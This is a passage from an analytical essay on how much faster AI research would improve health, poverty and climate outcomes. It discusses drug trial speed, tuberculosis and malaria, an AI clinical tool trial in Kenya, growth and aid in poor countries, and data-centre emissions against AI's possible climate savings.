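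Dario Amodei's case for tenfold faster discovery rests mostly on examples like CRISPR and on his experience as a biologist. CRISPR does show that a huge opportunity can go unnoticed for decades. But people know the story because the idea worked, and nobody keeps a list of ideas that looked just as promising and failed. Smarter researchers might still need long experiments to find out which promising ideas work.

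A more serious difficulty is that slow trials and approval limit how often researchers could learn from patients within ten years. On the earlier figures, a full round from discovery to approval takes 7.3 years even with AI, so only one fits into a decade. If trials and approval took one year, a round would take 1.3 years and seven would fit. The estimate of one round is too pessimistic, because researchers can learn a lot from early trials before the last one ends. Still, Amodei's forecast depends at least as much on faster trials as on faster discovery.

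### Could better drugs make trials faster?

Amodei answers that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so a company needs a huge study to show that it does more good than harm. Regulators move faster when a treatment works very well. They approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and he argues that two months would have been enough.

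Statistics supports part of this argument. Suppose a trial compares two equal groups, one of which takes the drug. To have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit at the usual standard of proof, researchers must record roughly this many events, such as fractures:

$$\text{events needed} \approx \frac{31.4}{(\ln h)^2}$$

Here $h$ is the rate of fractures with the drug divided by the rate without it. A trial of a drug that prevents a fifth of fractures ($h = 0.8$) needs about 630 fractures. If the drug prevents half of them ($h = 0.5$), the trial needs about 65. With the same number of patients, a trial that would take four years for the weaker drug could reach the required number for the stronger one in about six months. In practice it would have to run longer, because a bone drug takes time to work and some side effects appear only after years. The COVID vaccine trials also benefited from the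 fast spread of the virus, because enough participants caught it within months.

Teslo, who co-founded a project to make trials faster and more numerous, replies that a drug's chance of success is separate from the speed of its trial. Her main example is osteoporosis. Researchers can test bone drugs on rats whose ovaries have been removed, and the results predict human responses unusually well. Phase III trials for osteoporosis therefore succeed 83.7% of the time, compared with an average of 57.8% for all diseases. Yet the trials are still so long and expensive that only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

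If AI made predictions that good for every disease, the same number of Phase III trials would yield about 1.45 times as many successful drugs ($83.7/57.8$), although each trial would last as long as before. Patients might still get a cure sooner. Suppose companies test drugs for a disease one after another, and each attempt takes five years. The average wait for a success is 50 years if one drug in ten works, but 10 years if one in two works. Real companies test several drugs at once and abandon many failures early, so both waits would be shorter, but better predictions would still save a lot of time.

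Teslo was responding to an interview in which Amodei suggested that trials might take about one year. Her argument is convincing for diseases that develop slowly, such as osteoporosis and dementia. It is weaker for infections and fast-growing cancers, where a trial could quickly show that a very good drug works.

Researchers can also shorten a trial by using a surrogate endpoint, a measure that changes sooner than the outcome patients care about, such as bone density instead of fractures. American regulators accept short-term surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumours. One study found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment, and attributed the difference to the shorter trials.

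AI could help find surrogates by searching the results of old trials. But getting regulators to accept bone density as a surrogate in osteoporosis trials took 12 years, and Teslo blames scattered data, weak funding and an opaque approval process, not a lack of scientific ability. She also wants the United States to copy Australia, where most early trials need approval from an ethics committee but not from the national regulator. People in the industry told her that Australian sites start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast.

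Faster early trials would also improve the AI. Systems that design drugs learn mainly from data on cells and animals, which often respond differently from people. AI-designed drugs have too short a record in large trials to show how much predictions have improved. Predicting human responses better requires more human data, so in medicine the feedback loop that speeds up AI research would have to wait for trial results from patients.

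### Cures that do not reach patients

Many people die of diseases that doctors already know how to treat. Tuberculosis (TB) killed about 1.13 million people in 2025, more than any other single infectious agent, according to *WHO report* (Smith, 2026), a summary of the World Health Organization's latest figures. When the bacteria respond to ordinary drugs, treatment succeeds about 90% of the time. But of the 10.6 million people who fell ill, health services diagnosed and reported only 8.4 million. Some of the others were treated without being reported, but many got no treatment.

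WHO aimed to reduce TB deaths by 75% between 2015 and 2025, which would have meant about 435,000 deaths in 2025. The actual number was about 700,000 higher. This gap is only a rough guide to how many deaths existing tools could have prevented, since the target may have been too ambitious. Prompt treatment has already saved about 86 million lives since 2000, according to 王 (2026), in *世卫：2025年全球结核病发病和死亡人数继续下降*.

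New discoveries seem more likely to help with drug-resistant TB, because its treatment fails more often. About 370,000 people developed TB resistant to rifampicin, the most effective standard drug. Only 42% of them started treatment, which succeeds about 70% of the time.

| | Start treatment | Treatment succeeds | Successes per 100 people ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 42% | 70% | 29 |
| A perfect new drug that reaches the same people | 42% | 100% | 42 |
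| Today's drugs for everyone | 100% | 70% | 70 |

Even here, getting today's drugs to everyone who needs them would help far more than inventing a perfect drug that reached only the people already being treated. An expensive new drug might reach even fewer.

A discovery can also make delivery easier. Shorter courses of treatment, for example, are easier to finish and take up less of a clinic's time. The share of patients treated for rifampicin-resistant TB who received one of the newer six-month courses rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2025. A cheap test that needed no laboratory might save more lives than a stronger drug, because it would find people whom clinics now miss. AI-designed tests and treatments would do the most good if developers aimed for low cost and ease of use as well as medical effect.

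Fighting tuberculosis (TB) also depends on funding, which is far less than the target. *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule* (Shetty, 2026) reports that the world spent $6.6 billion on TB in 2025, compared with a target of $22 billion a year by 2027. International donors gave 14% less than in 2024.

Progress against malaria depends more on new discoveries. The disease killed about 610,000 people in 2024, slightly more than in 2023, according to Gulf Times' *WHO publishes malaria report 2025 showing deaths increase in 2024*. WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025) reports that wider use of better mosquito nets, vaccines and other new tools helped prevent about a million deaths in 2024. But mosquitoes are becoming resistant to some of the insecticides in nets, and the parasite to drugs, so researchers need to develop new products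 just to maintain the gains already made.

A much better malaria vaccine could also save many more children than the existing ones. In parts of Ghana, Kenya and Malawi, the first vaccine reduced deaths from all causes by 13% among eligible children. WHO estimates that wide use of the two current vaccines could prevent up to half a million child deaths by 2035, according to CIDRAP's *WHO celebrates progress against malaria, but warns that hurdles remain*. Over about ten years, that is up to 50,000 a year, or roughly 8% of the current annual toll.

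It would also have the rollout of earlier malaria vaccines to follow. By 2026, seven years after the first vaccine was first used in those three countries, 25 countries were introducing malaria vaccines to protect 10 million children a year, according to WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026*. That was quick for a new vaccine in poor countries, but slow compared with AI research.

### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

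AI might also improve the care that patients already receive. In low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had reached a clinic or hospital. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) cite this figure in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, which reports one of the first randomised trials of whether generative AI makes patients healthier.

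The trial took place in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi owned by a company called Penda Health. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere, typed their notes into a computer. For about half of them, a tool called AI Consult checked the notes and warned of possible mistakes. It ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. One officer told Michigan Public that the tool had helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed.

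An earlier study at the same company, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), reported that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. It did not establish whether patients recovered better.

Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the AI tool, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. They randomised officers instead of patients because an officer who had learned from the AI's warnings would still remember them when treating the next patient without it. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

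Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The officers with AI wrote better notes, and experts were more likely to judge their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate.

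Even a small benefit could be worthwhile, because the AI cost only four cents per patient. If the researchers' central estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients is right, the AI cost about $8 for each failure it prevented, not counting computers and training. Failures were rare in both groups, which left little room for improvement. The benefit might be larger for sicker patients, in less well-run clinics, or with one of today's much stronger models.

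A stronger model would not remove every obstacle. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, but the officers followed it fully in only about 20%. Many patients also went without basic tests. In both groups, officers judged about half of the adults they assessed to be at risk of diabetes, but tested fewer than 6% of those.

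## Poverty: how gains would reach the poor

Tests and medicines are hardest to afford for people in extreme poverty, who live on less than $3 a day, adjusted for price differences between countries. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) puts their number at 811 million, about one in ten people worldwide. The rate is falling very slowly, from 10.1% in 2024 to a projected 9.8% in 2026, according to a September update from the World Bank (2026). If poor countries grow only as fast as they did in the past decade, more people will be extremely poor in 2030 than today.

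Extreme poverty used to fall much faster. About 2.3 billion people were extremely poor in 1990, according to the World Bank's *Poverty*, and most of the decline since then came from economic growth in East and South Asia. But by 2030, 87% of the people who remain extremely poor will live in Sub-Saharan Africa or in countries with war or very weak governments. More than half of the world's poor live in countries where poverty is rising, according to *Extreme Poverty* (Mahler, 2026).

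### What an extra percentage point of growth would do

In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median economist forecast American growth of 2.5% a year in the late 2040s, or 3.5% if AI progress was rapid. If the income of someone on $3 a day grew at those rates for 20 years, it would reach

$$3 \times 1.025^{20} \approx \$4.92 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 3 \times 1.035^{20} \approx \$5.97$$

The extra $1.05 a day would make a great difference to a poor family. But the family would still live on less than $8.30 a day, as nearly half of humanity does now.

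A poor family might get much less than this, partly because of population growth. In a country whose population grows by 2.5% a year, annual output growth of 2.5% leaves average income at $3. Annual output growth of 3.5% raises it to only $3.64 after 20 years.

Economic growth can also miss the poorest people, as when a new mine raises GDP but employs few of them. Average consumption worldwide has risen about 70% since 1990, from $13 to $22 a day, while the average among the extremely poor has risen only about 10%, from $1.80 to $1.95, according to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*. This comparison exaggerates the problem because anyone whose consumption rises above $3 a day leaves the group, so the group's average can never reach $3, however many people escape.

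Comparing households within a region is fairer. Between 2000 and 2019, consumption in Sub-Saharan Africa grew faster in percentage terms among poorer households than among richer ones, but it grew slowly for both. Since 2019 the poorest have had almost no growth. So in the past, the main problem was slow growth in poor countries, more than poor households missing out on growth. AI could make poor households miss out more, because they own little besides their own labour, and much of the gain from automation may go to the owners of machines.

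### Routes to higher incomes

AI progress could raise the incomes of the poorest people in several ways, and most of them depend on more than software.

| Route | If only research and digital goods advance | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper goods | Phone services and advice get cheaper | Cheaper food, transport and building |
| Better farming | Forecasts and advice improve | Seed, fertiliser, water and credit |
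| Better schooling | Tutoring gets cheaper | Devices, electricity and, later, jobs |
| Jobs and exports | Some office exports may shrink | Factories, ports and reliable power |
| Public revenue | Tax offices catch more evasion | Incomes and profits to tax |
| Aid | Donors get only slightly richer | A decision to give more |

Cheap digital goods can't help much by themselves, because poor families spend so little on them. Suppose a family spends 5% of its budget on phone calls and data and 60% on food. Making calls and data free would let it buy about 5% more, while cutting food prices by a tenth would let it buy about 6% more. But cheaper food would hurt some of the poorest families, because they farm and sell part of their crop.

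Most adults in extreme poverty already work. Their employment rate is only six percentage points below that of other adults, but they earn far less. The World Bank estimates that raising employment in poor households to 75% of working-age adults would reduce extreme poverty by a fifth. Raising poor workers' earnings to those of comparable workers who aren't poor would reduce it by nearly half. In the poorest countries, the quickest gains would come from making farms and tiny family businesses more productive and from bringing more women into paid work.

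In the longer run, poor countries will need many more jobs. About 1.2 billion young people in developing economies will reach working age between 2025 and 2035, according to the World Bank's *The Global Jobs Challenge*. Exports created many jobs in Asia, but AI may make it harder for poor countries to create jobs this way. Call centres and similar businesses employ about 1.3 million people in the Philippines. On one large freelance platform, jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. Other studies find that AI has no measurable effect on outsourcing, or that it may increase outsourcing by making outsourced workers more productive.

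Lopsided progress could do the most harm through this route, since AI would compete for office exports long before it lowered the price of food or housing. The direct damage would fall mostly on people who are not extremely poor. Only 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries are at risk of automation by generative AI, compared with 14.2% in rich ones, according to the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026). But these figures cover only today's jobs, so they leave out people who would lose future work, such as a farmer's daughter who might have worked in a call centre in 2035.

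Building AI also creates exports. Developing countries supply about half of the world's exports of AI hardware and related products, but the leading suppliers among them are China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand, where few people are extremely poor. Most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so African governments can't easily tax their profits.

Aid is the one route that could work without any growth in poor countries. The average extremely poor person is $1.05 a day below the extreme poverty line. Raising all 811 million people exactly to the line would take about $310 billion a year at US prices, but fewer actual dollars because prices are lower where they live. By comparison, the World Bank expects the biggest American AI companies to spend more than $750 billion on infrastructure in 2026. In practice the transfers would cost more, because no government can identify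 every poor person or deliver cash cheaply in a war zone. AI does not yet solve the problem of identifying poor people, since algorithms that used mobile phone data in Bangladesh were not good enough at it.

Richer donors would not automatically give much more aid. Official aid was about $212 billion in 2024, and only part of it reached the poorest people. Suppose AI made every donor's economy 25% larger by 2050, as the median economist expected for the United States under rapid progress, and donors kept giving the same share of their income. Aid would rise by $53 billion a year, or 18 cents a day for each person who is now extremely poor. Donors could add four times as much by doubling the share they give, even without AI. Recently they have reduced aid instead, including a 14% cut in aid for tuberculosis.

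### Estimates for richer and poorer countries

In June 2026 the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* set out three scenarios for AI's effect on productivity from 2026 to 2039. Without AI, global total factor productivity (TFP) would grow about 0.8% a year. The right-hand column below shows what would happen to an income that would otherwise be $3 a day in 2039, if it rose in line with productivity.

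| Scenario | Extra TFP growth, percentage points a year | Daily income in 2039 |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of published estimates | 0.6 | $3.26 |
| Optimistic | 1.0 | $3.45 |
| As fast as the best decade on record | 1.9 | $3.90 |

This analysis assumes that AI would raise productivity by the same amount in poor countries as in rich ones. It calls its results an upper bound for that reason, and describes the assumption as especially optimistic for developing economies. It also leaves out the time firms need to adopt AI and the extra investment AI might bring, which would change the results in opposite directions.

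Rich countries would probably gain more than poor ones. IMF researchers estimate that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, 40% in emerging and developing economies, and 26% in low-income countries. In the most optimistic estimate that the World Bank cites, AI raises potential growth during the 2020s from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies, but only from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones. Those developing economies include China and India, so the gain for the poorest countries could be smaller still. At current trends, about two thirds of the gap in productivity gains comes from rich countries' wider adoption of AI, so the gap could narrow if poorer countries adopted it faster.

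*Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes an IMF scenario exercise with about 50 participants. They assumed that by the early 2030s AI could do a wide range of mental and manual tasks, then compared slow, uneven adoption with rapid adoption everywhere. In both cases they expected poorer countries to grow faster than without AI but to gain less than rich ones. These expectations are the participants' judgement rather than model results, and the exercise produced no growth figures by income group.

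The participants expected rapid adoption to raise world output more, but it was not clearly better for the poor. They expected cheap robots to bring factories back to rich countries and investors to leave countries with unreliable electricity. Rich countries would need fewer migrant workers and might admit fewer. If they did, many poor families would lose the money a relative sends home, which can be more than any local job pays. An early boom in rich countries could therefore leave some poor countries worse off, at least until machines became cheap enough for them to buy.

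### How technologies reach poor countries

New technologies now arrive in poor countries much sooner than they used to. Rich countries used the steam engine for about 80 years before poorer countries adopted it widely. The delay fell to 40 years for electricity and 20 for computers and the internet. Within six months of ChatGPT's launch, middle-income countries accounted for half of its traffic, according to the World Bank.

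But a technology can arrive in a country without many people using it. A country with one railway line has adopted railways, for example, even though most of its farmers still carry their crops to market by road. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied two centuries of technologies and found in 2018 that poor countries now adopt new technologies with less delay, but that the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively they use them has grown. They estimate that these two patterns explain about 80% of the income divergence between rich and poor countries since 1820.

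AI has so far followed the same pattern. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income ones. Only about one in four people in low-income countries used the internet in 2022. These figures imply that roughly one in 500 people there used ChatGPT.

Poor access to electricity and the internet explains part of the gap. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 32% of rural schools have no regular electricity and 68% have no dependable internet. Nearly 600 million people in the region lack electricity, and the World Bank and its partners aim to connect 300 million of them by 2030. AI might help engineers choose where to put power lines and solar panels. Crews would still have to install them, and somebody would have to lend the money to governments already deep in debt.

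### Trials with shopkeepers, pupils and farmers

In Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues tested whether AI helps people who already have a phone. From 640 small-business owners, they randomly chose a group to receive an assistant that ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Owners could ask it for business advice over WhatsApp. The researchers detected no average effect on revenue and profits. Owners whose businesses had been doing well did about 15% better with the assistant, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse.

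The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but the stronger owners were better at choosing which advice to follow and putting it into practice, as the World Bank also notes. Today's models might give struggling owners better advice, but a shopkeeper with no savings can't act on good advice to buy more stock. The result weakens the hope that free expertise will mostly help the poorest, though splitting one trial's participants into groups makes the estimates less certain.

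The results for schools are better. In Ghana, pupils used Rori, an AI mathematics tutor that works by text message, for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months. They gained nearly a year's more learning than other pupils, at a cost of about $5 each. They used Rori on top of their normal lessons, so some of the gain probably came from the extra 35 or so hours of mathematics. A teacher could also have provided those hours, but would very likely have cost more than $5 a pupil.

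In Nigeria in 2024, a World Bank team tested six weeks of after-school English sessions in which pupils used a chatbot under a teacher's guidance. English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. The comparison group had no extra sessions, so this trial too measured the combined effect of AI, a teacher and more time.

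Neither trial followed the pupils into work. Studies in many countries find that people earn roughly 9% more for each extra year of school. If a year's learning from Rori was worth as much, someone who would have earned $3 a day would earn about $3.27, and the extra earnings would cover the $5 within months. Rori would still be a very good investment if the true effect were a tenth as large. But 89% of ten-year-olds in Sub-Saharan Africa can't read and understand a simple text, so the children furthest behind may get the least from a tutor that sends text messages. The gain in earnings also depends on whether there is work that pays more for skill in mathematics.

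Farmers can benefit sooner. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts led some farmers to spend up to a third more on their farms, while others ended up with as much as $560 more in net savings. Farmers who expect good rain can safely buy more seed, and those who expect a drought can keep the money or look for other work. Both figures suggest that farmers believed the forecasts and acted on them, though neither measures income. The farmers could act on the forecasts because they already had land and seed and lacked only the information.

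### Cheap advice on basic phones

In the optimistic case, AI reaches poor people through the phones they already own. Services such as Ask Viamo Anything already answer spoken questions over an ordinary call, so farmers who can't read can use them. Nuru, an app that works without the internet, has identified crop disease from photos of leaves more accurately than agricultural advisers could. Such advisers are scarce in poor countries and take years to train.

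Faster AI research also helps the poor most directly here, because capable models keep getting smaller and cheaper. In 2022 a model as capable as the first ChatGPT needed 540 billion parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. By 2024 the smallest such model needed 3.8 billion, few enough to run on a phone, and the price of a given amount of output had fallen from about $20 to a few cents. If automated research continued that trend, a phone could run a better model for teaching or farming advice each year, even if nothing else in the village changed.

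The World Bank argues that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments quickly improve electricity, connectivity, skills and institutions. This is plausible as a claim about access to expert advice, but not as a forecast of income. A century of growth at 2.5% a year multiplies income about twelvefold. Doing that in ten years would take growth of 28% a year, nearly six times the rate in the most optimistic estimate for developing countries.

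AI research also does little to speed up several of the conditions. Basic phones are much more common than smartphones, but many people in low-income countries don't have even a basic phone. The largest models still work much worse in African languages than in English or French, and companies have little reason to fix this for customers who can't pay. By mid-2026 only one of the 25 low-income countries, Rwanda, had published a national AI strategy. Cheap advice should help a great many people somewhat, and those with the means to use it should gain the most.

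### Programmes that take decades to pay off

A donor who expects AI to make everyone rich soon might doubt whether it is worth funding slow work such as building schools. Suppose a programme would bring equal benefits every year for 20 years. Each year there is a chance $p$ that general abundance arrives, meaning that even the poorest people become rich enough not to need the programme. The share of its benefits that a donor should still expect to count is

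$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{t=1}^{20}(1-p)^t$$

At 1% a year, about 90% of the benefits remain, and at 5%, about 61%. The risk is greater for teaching a ten-year-old, because the child may not start earning for a decade and may then work for 40 years.

| Yearly chance of general abundance | Benefits in years 1–20 | Benefits in years 11–50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% |
| 5% | 61% | 25% |
| 20% | 20% | 1% |

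A 5% yearly chance of abundance is a bold forecast, since it makes abundance more likely than not within 14 years. Even so, a donor who believed it should choose the 20-year programme over one that helps people immediately, unless the immediate one does at least 61% as much good per dollar. Only someone close to certain of abundance within about a decade should give up on slow programmes altogether, and even that person would have a reason to give cash or medicine now, because people who are poor today need help before then.

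The value of the 20-year programme depends on when abundance reaches a village in eastern Congo, which could be long after an AI company automates its research. If abundance can't reach the village for ten years and has a 5% chance of arriving in each year after that, about 88% of the programme's benefits survive, compared with 61% if the 5% chance applies from the first year. The longer AI's gains take to reach the poorest people, the stronger the case for paying for schools and roads in the meantime.

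## Climate: emissions, data centres and slow replacement

Cuts in carbon dioxide emissions are worth having even if they come late, but the gas emitted in the meantime goes on warming the planet for centuries. If AI research raced ahead while power stations, cars and furnaces changed at their usual pace, each year of waiting would add some warming that later progress couldn't easily undo.

The amount is easy to estimate. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body on the subject, estimated that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C, whenever people emit it. Burning fuel released about 35 billion tonnes in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *AI and climate change*. Suppose AI could eventually help the world halve those emissions, but the economy takes ten years longer than it might have to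 use that help. The delay then costs

$$\frac{17.5 \times 10}{1000} \times 0.45 \approx 0.08°\text{C}$$

A thirty-year lag would add about 0.24°C of warming. By comparison, Evans (2026) reports in *IEA: ‘Largest energy shock in history’ is ‘turbocharging’ electrification* that the IEA's latest outlook has the world on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century. The outlook includes a path back to 1.5°C by 2100, but only after decades above that level. Cooling the planet again would probably require removing carbon dioxide from the air, which machines still do only on a tiny scale.

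### How long old equipment lasts

Most cuts in emissions require replacing a machine. Suppose power plants last 40 years and cars last 15, today's plants and cars are spread evenly across all ages, and every one built from tomorrow is clean.

| | Power plants | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Share replaced after 5 years | One eighth | One third |
| Share replaced after 10 years | One quarter | Two thirds |
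| Emissions still to come from the old ones | 20 years' worth | 7.5 years' worth |

The last row is half the lifetime because emissions fall in a straight line to zero. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) puts the power sector's emissions at about 15 billion tonnes a year. The old plants would therefore emit roughly another 300 billion tonnes, causing about 0.14°C of warming, even if nobody built another dirty plant.

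Real progress would be slower, because many new plants still burn coal or gas, and permits, grid connections and mineral supplies delay the clean ones. But owners can close plants before they wear out. If they closed every plant at 30 years old, the oldest quarter would shut at once and the total would fall to about 170 billion tonnes. So a discovery that made old plants unprofitable would do far more for the climate than one that only improved the next plant.

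### What data centres emit

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). That was about 1.7% of the world total of 28,200 TWh given in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. The IEA has four cases for future demand and treats the 2035 figures as exploratory.

| Case | 2030 (TWh) | 2035 (TWh) |
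|---|---|---|
| Base | 945 | 1,193 |
| Lift-Off: stronger demand, fewer bottlenecks | 1,008 | 1,637 |
| High Efficiency: same demand, less waste | 868 | 1,013 |
| Headwinds: slower adoption | 833 | 942 |

In the Base Case, the emissions from this electricity roughly double, from about 180 million tonnes a year to 350 million in 2035. IEA staff wrote in RiEnergia that emissions could reach 500 million tonnes if people adopt AI rapidly. Emitting 350 million tonnes a year for ten years would warm the planet by less than 0.002°C.

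These figures assume that grids get cleaner. If a unit of electricity caused as much carbon dioxide in 2035 as in 2024, data centres would emit about 520 million tonnes in the Base Case and 710 million in the Lift-Off Case. e-mc2.gr's *Power-hungry AI data centres seen driving demand for fossil fuels* points out that the estimates also leave out emissions from making chips, steel and cement. American developers who don't want to wait for a grid connection are planning their own gas plants, and the IEA thinks data centres could have 15 to 27 gigawatts of these by 2030, mostly in the United States. A gas turbine that starts up in 2029 could still be running in the 2060s, long after the first chips it powered have been scrapped.

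Faster AI research might not reduce electricity use. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but AI agents and video generators can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text answer. Cheaper AI also attracts more users. In the High Efficiency Case, data centres use only 15% less electricity in 2035 than in the Base Case.

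### What AI could save

The IEA estimated in 2025 that wide use of existing AI tools could cut emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035, four times what data centres emit in its Base Case. Tools that improve routes and driving, for example, make vehicles 5–10% more efficient, and tools that better control heating and cooling save about 10% of a building's energy. The estimate excludes any breakthroughs that AI might make in the next decade.

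Stern and colleagues arrive at a much larger saving of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, from only three sectors.

| Sector | Saving in 2035 (billion tonnes) | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.8 | Solar and wind farms deliver up to 20% more electricity |
| Meat and dairy | 0.9–3.0 | Substitutes take 18–50% of the market, instead of 8–14% |
| Cars and other light vehicles | 0.5–0.6 | People share more journeys, and electric vehicles' adoption rate is 25–28 percentage points higher |

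Stern and colleagues assume countries keep their announced climate pledges and count AI's savings on top of those. The food figure is the least certain. To reach its upper end, AI would have to find proteins that make substitutes taste better and cost no more than meat and milk, and millions of people would then have to change their diets by 2035. The power figure also looks optimistic, because most grids now waste much less than a fifth of their solar and wind output. Grids may waste more as they add solar panels, which would leave more for AI to save.

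Neither estimate subtracts the rebound, the extra consumption that efficiency encourages. The IEA gives the example of people switching from buses and trains to self-driving cars. Stern and colleagues also leave out AI's effect on high-emission activities, so if AI helped a company find more oil, their total would not change.

### If adoption lags

The IEA says there is "currently no momentum" that could ensure wide adoption of these tools, and that their total effect in 2035 could be marginal. If progress is lopsided, data centres would keep growing because AI companies need them for research, but hauliers, builders and grid operators would be slow to change their habits. The table shows how AI's net effect on emissions changes as adoption falls. A plus sign means that AI reduces emissions overall.

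| Share of the modelled savings achieved | IEA savings, data centres emit 350 | IEA savings, data centres emit 500 | Stern's lowest savings, highest data-centre emissions (1,600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +1,050 | +900 | +1,600 |
| 50% | +350 | +200 | 0 |
| 25% | 0 | −150 | −800 |
| 10% | −210 | −360 | −1,280 |

*Millions of tonnes in 2035.*

The IEA's figures imply that the world needs to achieve a quarter of the possible savings to offset the data centres' emissions, or 36% if AI use grows rapidly. Stern and colleagues' figures put the break-even point between 7% and 50%, depending on which ends of their ranges are right. Adoption could easily still be below a quarter in 2035. The IEA finds that most successes so far are individual case studies, and energy companies name a lack of digital skills as their biggest obstacle. Many regulated utilities also earn a fixed return on what they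 build, which gives them a reason to prefer a new substation to software that would make it unnecessary.

Even the worst result in the table is less than 4% of today's emissions from fuel. Missed emissions savings are the greater loss, and most of these savings don't depend on bigger data centres. Tools for running a factory or a grid usually use small, specialised models that need a tiny fraction of a chatbot's computing power. A country could adopt these tools widely without any further AI research.

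Slow economic change would also avoid some emissions. The IEA estimates that an AI-driven boom could raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035. If emissions rose in proportion, they would increase by roughly 350 to 1,400 million tonnes, and the upper figure would offset all the emissions savings the IEA estimates. Broad automation is therefore not necessarily better for the climate than progress concentrated in AI research, at least until the richer economy has replaced its equipment.

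### Research that needs little else to change

Grid software is the best candidate for quick savings because it makes better use of existing equipment. Power lines can safely carry more on a cold, windy day than on a hot, still one, and software that tracks the weather can let operators use that extra capacity. The IEA suggests that such tools could free up to 175 gigawatts of transmission capacity without new lines, according to e-mc2.gr's *AI Surge Could Mean Grid Strain or Gain, Depending on Policy*. That is about twice the highest demand Texas has ever recorded. In Chile, a forecasting model up to 15% more accurate than the previous standard has already helped the grid take in more wind power. Using even 1% more renewable energy would cut emissions by 120 million tonnes by 2035, according to *The International Energy Agency examines the energy costs and potential savings*.

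New materials could eventually matter more but would take much longer. The IEA describes an American laboratory where AI predicted the properties of possible battery materials 1,500 times faster than standard calculations. One candidate might reduce the lithium in a battery by about 70%. Google DeepMind's GNoME has proposed more than two million crystal structures. These are still predictions, and somebody has to make each material, test it over years of charging and build a factory to produce it. If a battery discovered in 2027 were in every new car by 2032, which would be very quick, only a third of cars on the road would have it by 2037.

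There is still a strong case for the research. Stern and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that almost half of the emissions cuts needed for net zero by 2050 would come from technologies still at the prototype or demonstration stage. But software alone can't insulate a house, rebuild a steel furnace or string a power line. Like nursing on a hospital ward, that work needs people or capable robots.

### Hurricane forecasts

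Weather forecasting is the clearest case of a purely digital advance that already protects people. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. AFP reported in November 2026 that the three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's model are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry found that through early September the model had predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, but had predicted their strength only about as well.

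An extra day gives hospitals time to move patients and families time to leave. It also spares people from fleeing a storm that will miss them. New forecasting models spread easily because agencies already have an audience and warning systems, and only need to replace the model. Google's Flood Hub sends flood warnings up to five days ahead in more than 80 countries.

A forecast doesn't strengthen roofs or slow warming, though, and a family without a car or a shelter may be unable to act on the forecast. Adapting to heat takes even more equipment, and the IEA expects global demand for cooling to overtake demand for heating this year.

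### Solar power as a test

Optimists reply that a technology can spread without robots or much persuasion if it is cheap enough, and solar power is their best example. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, the cost of electricity from large solar farms fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023. Over roughly the same period, solar's share of the world's electricity rose from about 0.2% to about 7%. In 2025 solar contributed more than any other source to the growth in global energy supply, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*. EnergyMagz reports that renewables as a whole caught up with coal in electricity generation that year. Ordinary factories and builders did this while economic growth stayed normal.

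Solar power took a long time to become cheap. Bell Labs demonstrated the first practical silicon cell in 1954, and much of the later fall in price came from manufacturing. The price of panels has dropped by about 20% each time total production has doubled. At that rate, a 90% fall takes about ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase in total production. AI could shorten the decades of laboratory work and might find a material that is cheap from the start, but companies would still have to build the factories to produce it.

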